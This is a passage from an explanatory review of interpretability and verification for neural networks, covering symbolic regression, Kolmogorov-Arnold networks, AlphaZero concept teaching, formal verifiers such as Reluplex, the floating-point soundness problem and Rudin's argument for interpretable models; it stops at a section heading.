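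Methods that look only at inputs and outputs avoid this problem, and Hailesilassie recommends them for deep networks. But they still have to express the result in terms of the inputs, which worked for the 57 to 64 named inputs in Trepan's DNA experiments but would not work for pixels, which have no useful names. Inventing example images is also harder, because choosing each pixel separately produces something like television static. A tree that matches the network's outputs on static might not match them on photographs.

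Text has a similar problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word sequences, nearly all of them nonsense. Kodavanti and colleagues leave images and text to future work. Leandro considers the Levenberg–Marquardt method impractical for very large networks, and the method already needed a shortcut for the mushroom data, which has 111 inputs.

A compromise is to convert only the last part of the process into rules. Bizzaro and Daniele place learned logical rules on top of a neural network that turns raw data into symbols, and train both together. A lender could use a network to read scanned bank statements and output "late payment: yes", then apply the 2-of-3 rule. Nobody could follow how the network read the scan, but an applicant could see which facts led to the denial and dispute any that were wrong.

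## Cases in which people learned something from a network

Rules extracted from a network can match it closely without teaching anyone anything new. Advocates of extraction promised that experts would also gain knowledge and analysts would gain insight into their data.

There is little evidence from the 1990s. The DNA rules showed that biologists could drop part of their starting knowledge. Craven and Shavlik also describe a project that trained recurrent networks to predict whether each of five exchange rates would rise or fall the next day, and then extracted state machines from them. The state machines were almost as accurate as the networks (53.1% versus 53.4%), and both were slightly better than guessing. But Craven and Shavlik don't mention anyone learning anything about currencies from the project.

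Clearer cases come from physics, where knowledge often takes the form of a formula.

### Searching for a formula

In symbolic regression, a computer searches for the form of a formula as well as its constants, whereas in ordinary curve fitting a person chooses the form. The computer combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division, and keeps the combinations that fit the data well. Ten symbols can make 10¹⁶ different strings of 16 symbols, which is too many to try, so most programs imitate natural selection, as Kodavanti and colleagues did with rules.

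A longer formula can nearly always fit better, if only by copying noise. The program therefore reports the best formula it has found at each length, and a further rule picks one of them. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the formula with the largest relative drop in error for each unit of added length:

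score = −Δ log(error) ÷ Δ length

In one of their tests, simulated particles attracted each other with a force proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the distance between them. The table gives some of the formulas the search found for this force, with scores calculated from the errors. In the formulas, m₂ is the mass of the other particle, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances to it.

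| Length | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The selected formula, of length 16, is the correct law. It combines Δx and Δy because it gives the force along a tilted axis. The longer formula has a slightly lower error, but its extra constant doesn't correspond to anything in the simulated force.

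### Fitting the parts separately

Cranmer and colleagues also tried symbolic regression directly on the motion of six particles. The resulting formula for one particle's acceleration was meaningless and fitted badly, because the search had too many combinations to try. If a law has two parts and each has a billion candidate formulas, there are 10¹⁸ possible pairs. Fitting each part separately takes only two billion attempts, but it requires the values that pass from one part to the other, which the data don't include.

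A trained network can supply these values if its parts correspond to the parts of the law. Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, in which one small network takes a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers called a "message". The graph network adds up all the messages for a particle, and a second small network turns the total into an acceleration. In Newton's mechanics, a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass, so the messages could turn out to be forces.

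Nothing in ordinary training makes them forces, though. A network with 100 message channels can spread the information over them in any mixture. Cranmer and colleagues therefore compared four kinds of training on four force laws, each in two and three dimensions:

| Message channels | Force laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 100, unrestricted | 0 |
| 2 or 3, matching the dimensions of space | 8 |
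| 100, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero | 6 |
| 100, with random noise and a different penalty | 4 |

The unrestricted networks predicted the particles' motion about as well as those with few channels. On springs in two dimensions, for example, their error was 0.047, against 0.046 for networks with two channels. So it may be impossible to extract a readable law from an accurate network, but the same method succeeds once the designers give the network a structure that resembles the answer.

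### A new formula for dark matter

The researchers already knew the laws in those tests, but they then turned to a problem with no known exact formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is, using the halo's mass and the masses and positions of its neighbours. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. After training with the penalty, only one of the network's 100 message channels carried any information.

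A hand-made formula served as the comparison. With δ for the excess density, M for the halo's own mass, and Mⱼ and dⱼ for the mass and distance of a neighbour, the two formulas are:

hand-made: δ = C₁ + (C₂ + C₃M)e, where e = ΣMⱼ for neighbours within 20 units

extracted: δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ(C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

The hand-made formula had an average error of 0.121. The extracted formula's average error was 0.0882, which is 27% lower. Cranmer and colleagues call the result a new law for dark matter.

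The constants make the extracted formula look less new. The fitted exponent C₇ is 20.3, so large that a neighbour's influence drops sharply around a certain distance rather than fading gradually, as the formula seems to allow. A neighbour 10% inside that distance has 89% of its full effect, and one 10% outside it has only 13%. This is almost the same kind of cut-off as in the hand-made formula, except that the distance was set by computer. The extracted formula also has seven adjustable constants and the hand-made one only three, so some of the improvement may come from extra flexibility. Cranmer and colleagues left a detailed physical interpretation to a later study.

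A further test gives better evidence for the formula. The researchers hid the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and repeated the extraction. They got a formula of the same form, whose average errors were:

| | Halos used in training | Hidden, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate on familiar halos, but the formula was much more accurate on the hidden ones. As with NeuroRule's medical rules, the readable version was most useful where it disagreed with the network. But all the halos came from one simulation, so the test does not show that the formula holds for the real universe.

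### Newton's law from planetary orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the same approach to the solar system. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and kept three more years for testing. Instead of giving the network each body's mass, they gave each body one adjustable number, which they fitted during training along with the weights.

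The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that computes forces. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the one with the highest score had the form of Newton's law of gravitation:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

When they put this formula in place of the network's force function and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%. The network's predicted orbits began to drift after several months, while the formula with the new masses did as well as Newton's law with the true masses. The formula should also work for a galaxy, which the network could not handle because it is accurate only on cases like those in its training data.

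This rediscovery is impressive, but the researchers gave the network a lot of help. They built in two of Newton's laws of motion, used coordinates suited to the problem, and rotated the data at random so that the network would not treat any direction as special. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needed such prior knowledge. The data also followed the law of gravity more closely than raw observations would, because they came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates positions by fitting known equations of motion, including gravity, to telescope and spacecraft measurements.

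### Networks made of curves

Another approach is to build the whole network from parts that a person can recognise. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which have a curve on each connection instead of a weight. Each curve turns one number into another, and each neuron adds up the numbers that arrive. The curves consist of short pieces joined smoothly, and training adjusts their shapes.

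One of their examples shows how such a network can match a formula:

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

The first layer needs four curves that square the inputs. Two neurons add the squares in pairs, two more curves take the sines of those sums, a neuron adds the sines, and a last curve takes the exponential. A network of this size has 11 connections, each with its own curve, and the remaining four curves can be flat at zero. If training finds these shapes, a person can replace each curve with the named function it resembles and read off the formula.

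The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which proves that any continuous function of several variables, on a bounded range, can be built from addition and functions of one variable. But these one-variable functions can be so jagged that they are useless for training. Liu and colleagues rely on the hope that most functions in science can be built from smooth ones, possibly with more layers. They claimed better accuracy and interpretability than ordinary networks on small scientific problems, and wrote that the method had helped to "(re)discover" laws in mathematics and physics.

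Critics soon tested the claim about accuracy. *KAN or MLP* (2024) compared Kolmogorov-Arnold networks with ordinary ones of equal size or using an equal amount of computation. The Kolmogorov-Arnold networks did better only at representing formulas, and generally did worse on images, text, sound and standard machine learning problems. Even their advantage on formulas came mainly from their flexible curves, since ordinary networks given the same curves matched or beat them. *Exploring the Limitations of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Classification* (2024) found that converting the networks into formulas took a lot of manual work and made them less accurate.

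*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that the conversion is difficult because a curve can be accurate without resembling any simple function, so it includes named functions during training instead of trying to match them afterwards. *KAN-SR* (2025) uses the networks to guide symbolic regression. A later version of the original design can multiply numbers directly, which the first version could do only indirectly, for example as xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

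These changes make the method more practical, but its scientific results are still hard to separate from what people already knew. *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), for example, recovers a relation between the masses of subatomic particles that physicists worked out in the early 1960s.

### Teaching grandmasters without a formula

People can also learn from a network without a symbolic version of it. AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the network, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, later looked for concepts that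 people did not yet have.

They worked in four steps:

1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger along the chosen line. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept, and kept the concept only if this version then did better on new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
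3. They removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these were not more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.
4. They turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles, and counted AlphaZero's move as the solution.

Four grandmasters each solved puzzles on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

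| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters' score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small pawn move next to the black king. The pawn move looks unimportant, but it makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. A grandmaster who had missed all four puzzles on this concept solved two of the four new ones.

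The players were extremely strong, and three were rated 2700 to 2800, according to the preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). The preprint also reports that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. Those answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

Still, the experiment is weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts, because it had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. They may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, which Schut and colleagues acknowledge but consider less likely for such experienced players. When Schut and colleagues taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they did test random positions for comparison, and these helped less. They report that the grandmasters gained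 an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The numbers of puzzles solved imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is probably still statistically significant, but much less certain than the reported error suggests.

If the teaching worked, the players learned something that nobody could write down in full. Schut and colleagues say that their descriptions may not capture the concepts completely. A player can use such knowledge at the board, but an outsider can't check it line by line as they could a written rule.

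### Telling a discovery from a good fit

Many formulas can fit the same data. Between 0 and 0.5, for example, x − x³/6 differs from sin x by less than 0.06%. At x = 3, however, sin x is 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5. Data from small values of x barely distinguish the two formulas, so a search that uses only those data might well return the wrong one.

In practice, a formula can fit the data closely without being the right one. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used a language model to guide the search for formulas and tested it on biology problems with known answers. The best method's typical error was less than a ten-millionth of the variation in the data, but its average score for finding the right formula was only 0.167 out of 1. Even in the orbit study, a longer formula predicted exactly the same orbits as a shorter one, apparently Newton's, so only the preference for short formulas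 could separate them.

*ERBench* (2026) argues that researchers should test formulas outside the range of the training data, but warns that even these tests may not distinguish between the candidate formulas. *MorphingNet* (2026) requires only that a formula be accurate within the range of the data and consistent with established theory, even if it is not the true formula, if one exists. Newton's law of gravity meets only this standard, since general relativity is more accurate.

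Agreement with the network is therefore not enough to show that a formula describes the world. The formula should also predict new measurements that neither the network nor the formula search used, preferably under different conditions. The dark-matter formula passed a test under different conditions, but only within the same simulation. If networks with other designs led to the same formula, that would be further evidence, because a quirk of one design could not explain the result.

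A formula from 2026 passed a stricter test, although nobody extracted it from a network's weights. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) studies how strongly waves on deep water interact. A known procedure calculates the exact strength for any allowed set of frequencies, but gives no general formula. Researchers working with an AI agent had found one in March 2026 for the case where two of the waves travel in the opposite direction to the others.

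The case shows how a formula can be exactly right in one range and wrong in another. For five waves, apart from a common factor, the first term of the strength is β⁴, where β is the lower frequency of the two opposite waves. If β² is 10 and the squared frequencies of the other three waves are all above 10, the result is 100. If one of the three is 7 and the other two stay above 10, the correct formula subtracts (10 − 7)², which gives 91. A formula with only the first term still gives 100.

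Before the complete formula was published, Zhou and colleagues asked AI agents to rediscover it. Agents found a formula that was correct in at least one range in 15 of 18 attempts, but they found the complete formula in only four. Symbolic regression did not find it, with or without a language model. A team of three agents, one of which coordinated and checked the work of the other two, found the complete formula in both of its attempts.

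The same kind of team then found a new formula for six waves, three of them travelling in the opposite direction. The formula agreed with the exact calculation in all 140 tests, which covered 58 ranges, and people verified it too. Zhou and colleagues note that these tests don't prove the formula for every set of frequencies, and it describes idealised waves in one dimension. But the exact calculation didn't depend on the agents' reasoning, so physicists can check and use the formula without understanding the networks that proposed it.

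## Proofs and checks on networks and on their symbolic versions

Physicists could test the new wave formulas against an exact calculation. No such calculation exists for a network that guides aircraft or diagnoses patients, and Craven and others hoped that a readable symbolic version would let people check the network. But people can also check the network itself. In formal verification, a program proves mathematically that a model has a stated property for every input in a given range, and the proof can succeed even if nobody understands how the model works.

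### Bounding, splitting and searching

Take an invented network that measures how far an aircraft has drifted from its course. The input x is the drift in kilometres, negative for left and positive for right. One hidden neuron handles each direction, and the output adds them up:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

output = h₁ + h₂

An alarm goes off if the output exceeds 1.5. The engineers want to prove that it stays silent whenever the drift is between −1 and 1. Testing a thousand values of x would not prove this, because infinitely many would remain untested.

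The simplest method works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can have. Both h₁ and h₂ are between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. This interval is too wide to prove the property because it includes the case where both neurons equal 1. That case is impossible, since the aircraft would have to be a kilometre left and a kilometre right of its course at the same time.

A verifier can remove this impossible combination by splitting the problem at the point where a ReLU changes its behaviour:

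| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x is 0 or more | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| x is 0 or less | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the alarm stays silent.

Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore split a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. If a neuron's sum is always positive or always negative over the range, its ReLU behaves the same way throughout and needs no split.

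Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that the sum is at most 1, which proves the property without any split. Ordinary intervals fail here because they ignore that both neurons depend on x, while bounds written in terms of x keep that dependence.

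Verifiers also search for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. If the alarm went off at 0.9, a drift of 0.95 would be a counterexample. The search ends with a counterexample or a proof that covers every case, unless time runs out first.

### From aircraft advice to larger networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used splitting to verify 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes and were meant to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier specialised tools had verified only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

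Reluplex proved that all 42 networks tested never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The proofs took just under eight hours in total. Checking another property took more than four and a half days and left four networks undecided. After Reluplex split about a tenth of the ReLUs, its bounds often settled the rest.

The engineers required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice for distant and slower aircraft. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The requirement was therefore wrong, which a verifier such as Reluplex can't detect.

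These networks are now an easy test. In July 2026, three of the 13 tools in an annual contest settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The contest report, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, covers networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with limits like those in the drift example. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest. Some of its results were:

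| Networks | Parameters | Typical property | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is right for a type of encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | A change in one direction never moves the prediction the wrong way | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, for photographs | 138 million | Small changes to a picture don't change the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |
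| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to a picture don't change the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to a picture don't change the answer | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size alone doesn't determine how hard the proofs are, although these tests also differ in how large a change they allow. The traffic-sign networks are modest evidence against the idea that decimal weights are the main obstacle. Almost all of their parameters are −1 or 1, and in one network all of them are, yet no tool proved any property of them. The evidence is only modest because many of the properties were false and few of the tools could handle these networks.

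The properties that can be checked for image networks are narrow. Nobody can write a condition that covers every picture of a stop sign, so the verifier starts from one photograph and checks all the pictures that differ slightly from it. Rules about pixels have the same problem. But engineers can use the five inputs of ACAS Xu to state what should happen in a whole class of encounters.

Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. That test's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch.

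### When the proof and the computer do different arithmetic

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and sums as exact numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. In the earlier example, rounding could push the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 just above a lender's cut-off of 0.6. Some computers could then deny an applicant with this score, even if a proof in exact arithmetic shows that the lender never does.

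Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited floating-point error to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's results for a trained network.

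Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the network would still run on a machine that rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a method can be correct about the exact network but wrong about the network as it actually runs. They also showed that someone could design a network to pass verification and then behave differently on certain machines. Every verifier they tested missed some of these networks.

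In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter mainly for cases very close to a decision boundary, but they are hard to rule out completely. A computer can add even ten numbers in 34,459,425 different ways, depending on which sums it does first, and graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

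They suggest running the network in an environment that fixes the precision, rounding and order of operations, and having the verifier follow exactly the same steps. Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and allows a firm limit on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard require a verifier either to model rounding accurately or to allow for more error than can occur. The lender could, for instance, prove that no score exceeds 0.59 before relying on a cut-off of 0.6.

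The contest organisers changed the rules for this reason. They now run every claimed counterexample in one fixed version of the software. A counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property in that version without any tolerance. Ladner and colleagues concede that some borderline cases will still depend on the details of the computation.

Some symbolic models avoid the problem. A scorecard with small whole-number points gives the same total whatever order the points are added in, and a decision tree that only compares inputs with thresholds does no addition. A formula with decimal constants does not avoid the problem, even if it is easy to read.

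### Proving properties of a tree

A tree can also be much easier to verify than a network. We can prove that the credit tree never denies an applicant with no late payment and low debt by following one path to "approve". A tree with a thousand leaves has at most a thousand paths to check, while a network with only 20 ReLUs can have a million cases.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama used this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their method, VIPER, turns a network that controls something, such as the paddle in a video game, into a decision tree. It repeats three steps:

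1. The tree plays the game, badly at first.
2. The network gives the action it would have chosen in each situation that came up.
3. VIPER trains a new tree on all the answers so far, with more weight on situations where a wrong action would be costly.

TREPAN also queries a network on new cases, but it generates them, while VIPER collects its cases by playing the game. The difference matters because a small mistake can lead a controller into situations that the network itself would never have reached.

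The researchers then proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. These proofs rely on a mathematical description of how the ball or the pole moves, so they hold for the real system only if that description is accurate.

VIPER's proofs are useful because the tree can replace the network as the controller. Suppose a lender instead extracts a tree, proves that it never denies anyone with a clean record, and keeps using the network. The network could still deny people with clean records wherever it disagrees with the tree. Thirty yes/no facts about an applicant have about a billion possible combinations, so even perfect agreement on a million test cases would leave most of them untested. A proof about a surrogate covers the deployed system only if the surrogate itself is deployed, or if someone proves that it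 always agrees with the network.

Proving that the tree and the network agree means showing that they give the same output on every input, which is itself a network verification problem. If a tool can solve it, the lender could probably have proved the property of the network directly. Using a tree is still worthwhile if people want to read it or if there are many properties to check.

### Rules that hold for the network itself

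Extracted rules can also be proved one at a time. In 1994, long before the current verifiers, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* described a method based on "validity intervals", which tests a rule by assuming it is false and trying to derive a contradiction.

In the drift example, the rule is "if the drift is between −1 and 1, the output is at most 1.5". If the output were more than 1.5, both neurons would have to be above 0.5, since neither can exceed 1. But h₁ is above 0.5 only if x is more than 0.5, and h₂ only if x is less than −0.5. No number is both, so the rule holds. Thrun's program narrows the intervals in the same way, forwards and backwards through the layers, until one is empty or nothing changes. His networks used the logistic function instead of ReLUs.

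The method does not require naming any hidden neuron, and any rule it proves holds in the network without exception. But it can fail to prove a true rule because it treats each layer separately.

Thrun tested it on a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. The question was which angles are safe and which would drive the arm into the table. The program started from a random position and widened the range of angles for as long as it could prove that the answer stayed the same. One of the resulting rules is short: if the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, the position is safe. It covers 17.1% of all positions. But the later rules covered less and less:

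| Rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The rules describe boxes with straight sides, but the border between safe and unsafe is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space. Thrun doubted that every network has a compact set of accurate rules, and wrote that networks "are their own best description". The proofs also apply only to the network, so if it had misjudged where the arm would go, the program could have proved that a dangerous position was "safe".

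Wurm's proof that checking a rule is coNP-complete fits this experience. Wurm also proved a limit on what rules can express. If a finite set of if-then or M-of-N rules exactly determines a ReLU network's numerical output, such as a risk score, for every input, then the network must give everyone the same number. If the score varies at all, one can slightly change the network's output in some region of inputs without breaking any rule. For example, a rule can guarantee that a score is between 0.3 and 0.4, but it can't determine the exact score. The theorem doesn't apply to approve-or-deny decisions. A finite set of rules can describe these exactly if the conditions can use weighted sums of inputs, though the set may be enormous.

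Wurm also showed that it can be hard to tell whether a set of rules contradicts itself or leaves some outputs undetermined. These hardness results concern the worst case. Direct verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet the contest tools solve many instances in seconds. Thrun had verified extracted rules three decades before Wurm, who writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried it.

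*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer tool that looks for rules about neurons inside the network. The tool records the neurons' activity on many examples, trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from that activity, and passes the best rules to a verifier. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the verifier took 15 seconds to prove a rule with 12 conditions for the digit 5.

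That rule is less impressive than it sounds. Its conditions apply to the final layer, which has one neuron per digit and gives the digit with the highest value as the answer. They require the value for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the values for eight of the other nine digits to be below 1,800. These conditions alone rule out every answer except 5 and 9, so the verifier had little left to prove.

A rule for the digit 2, based on an earlier layer, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, the verifier had ruled out only six of the nine other digits. Both proofs also cover only a limited region around the training examples that fit the rule. Gopinath and colleagues later extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, but did not report proofs for them. The rule for predicting CLIP's mistakes was right in only 36% of the new cases it applied to and caught only 8%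 of the mistakes.

Prophecy's rules also show that a rule can be provable without being readable. "Neuron 7 is at most 1,388.8" is a precise condition, but it doesn't help a person understand why the network gave its output. Thrun's rule about the robot's joint angles is both provable and readable because people know what a joint angle is.

### Opaque models with checkable answers

Sometimes people can check a model's answer without examining the model. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but it is easy to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

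Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step against fixed rules of logic. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI's AI came with a proof in Lean. Nobody had to inspect the model's weights to know that the proof was valid. People still had to check that the statement in Lean expressed the hypothesis, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would not have refuted it. But that statement is far shorter and easier to read than the model.

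A valid proof isn't necessarily enlightening. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the same result within days, which would have been pointless if they had only wanted to know whether it was true.

Programs can come with proofs as well. For example, the specification for a sorting program could require its output to be in order and contain exactly the same items as its input. If an AI model writes both the program and a proof that it meets this specification, a checker can confirm the proof without knowing anything about the model. People then run the program rather than the model, so the proof covers the system they use.

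Network verifiers are only partly checkable in this sense. The runner-up in the 2026 contest, Vibecheck, was written with an AI coding tool in about two months, and the organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect. Anyone can confirm a counterexample it finds by running the network on that input, but users have to trust its code when it reports that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

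This approach does not carry over to a loan decision, because there is no specification of the right answer. Gopinath and colleagues observe that neural networks often learn from examples, without any statement of what they should do. A lender could define the right decision as approving everyone who would repay, but nobody can check on the day of the decision whether an applicant will repay, and if the lender denies the loan, nobody will ever find out. People may also disagree about how much risk a lender should accept, or whether a short credit history should count.

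A lender can still specify parts of what it wants. It could try to prove that one more late payment never turns a denial into an approval, as contest tools proved similar properties of the networks for aircraft parts. It could also check that a clerk or a computer applied the "2 of 3" rule correctly to an applicant's facts. But a bad model can pass both tests. A model that denied everyone would satisfy the late-payment property, and a correctly applied rule can still be a poor way to choose borrowers.

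An AI model could also write a scorecard instead of making the decisions itself. No checker could certify that it was the right scorecard, but the lender could see what raises or lowers a score, measure how often the scorecard would have been wrong on past loans, and use it without the model that wrote it.

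## Accuracy comparisons between symbolic models and black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that replacing a neural network with a scorecard usually sacrifices little or no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful facts about a case, as they often are in lending, medicine and criminal justice.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The argument has three steps:

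1. A surrogate that explains a black box must sometimes be wrong about it. If it were always right, it could replace the black box.
2. With meaningful inputs, a readable model is usually about as accurate as a complicated one.
3. For high-stakes decisions, people should therefore use the readable model and stop explaining black boxes.

Rudin points out that even a surrogate model whose predictions nearly always match the black box's may use different features. For example, age and criminal record are correlated with race in US data on reoffending, so a surrogate could predict a model's output from race even if the model never uses race.

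The first step is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. A statement about part of a network's behaviour can be true without exception. For example, Thrun proved that his rules for the robot arm always held. But such statements can leave many cases unexplained.

When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. Readability can therefore improve accuracy over the course of a project, even if it gives no advantage on a fixed data set.

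Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies find them harder to sell. She proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

### Why a simple, accurate model often exists

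In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name for data that many different models describe about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models of a chosen kind whose error on the training data is close to the lowest possible:

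error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ

If the best model misclassifies 20% of past applicants and θ is one percentage point, every model that misclassifies 21% or fewer belongs to the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models considered that belong to this set.

Suppose that this ratio is *r*, and that *N* of the models are simple. If the simple models are like a random sample of all the models, the chance that at least one of them is in the set is approximately

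1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

The Rashomon set contains the models in a class that are about as accurate as the best one, and the Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that it makes up. If 500 simple models are treated as independent random draws from the class, the chance that at least one is in the set is 99.3% when the ratio is 1%, but only 39% when it is 0.1%. Under this assumption, a large Rashomon set therefore makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists.

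Semenova and colleagues call the random sample an artificial assumption. Simple models can all share the same weakness. For instance, if the right answer depends on whether an odd number of ten facts are true, every points-based scorecard will be far less accurate than that rule. A second version of the argument drops random sampling and assumes instead that small changes to a model change its error only slightly, and that every complex model has a simple one close to it.

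Measuring the Rashomon set directly is often impractical. But if very different learning algorithms reach nearly the same accuracy, the set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

A large set of similarly accurate models also means that accuracy alone does not determine who gets a loan. Two models that each classify 80% of applicants correctly can disagree on as many as 40% of them. Rudin sees this as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. But an applicant may object to being denied by the chosen model when a similarly accurate one would have approved the loan.

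### Three rules against COMPAS

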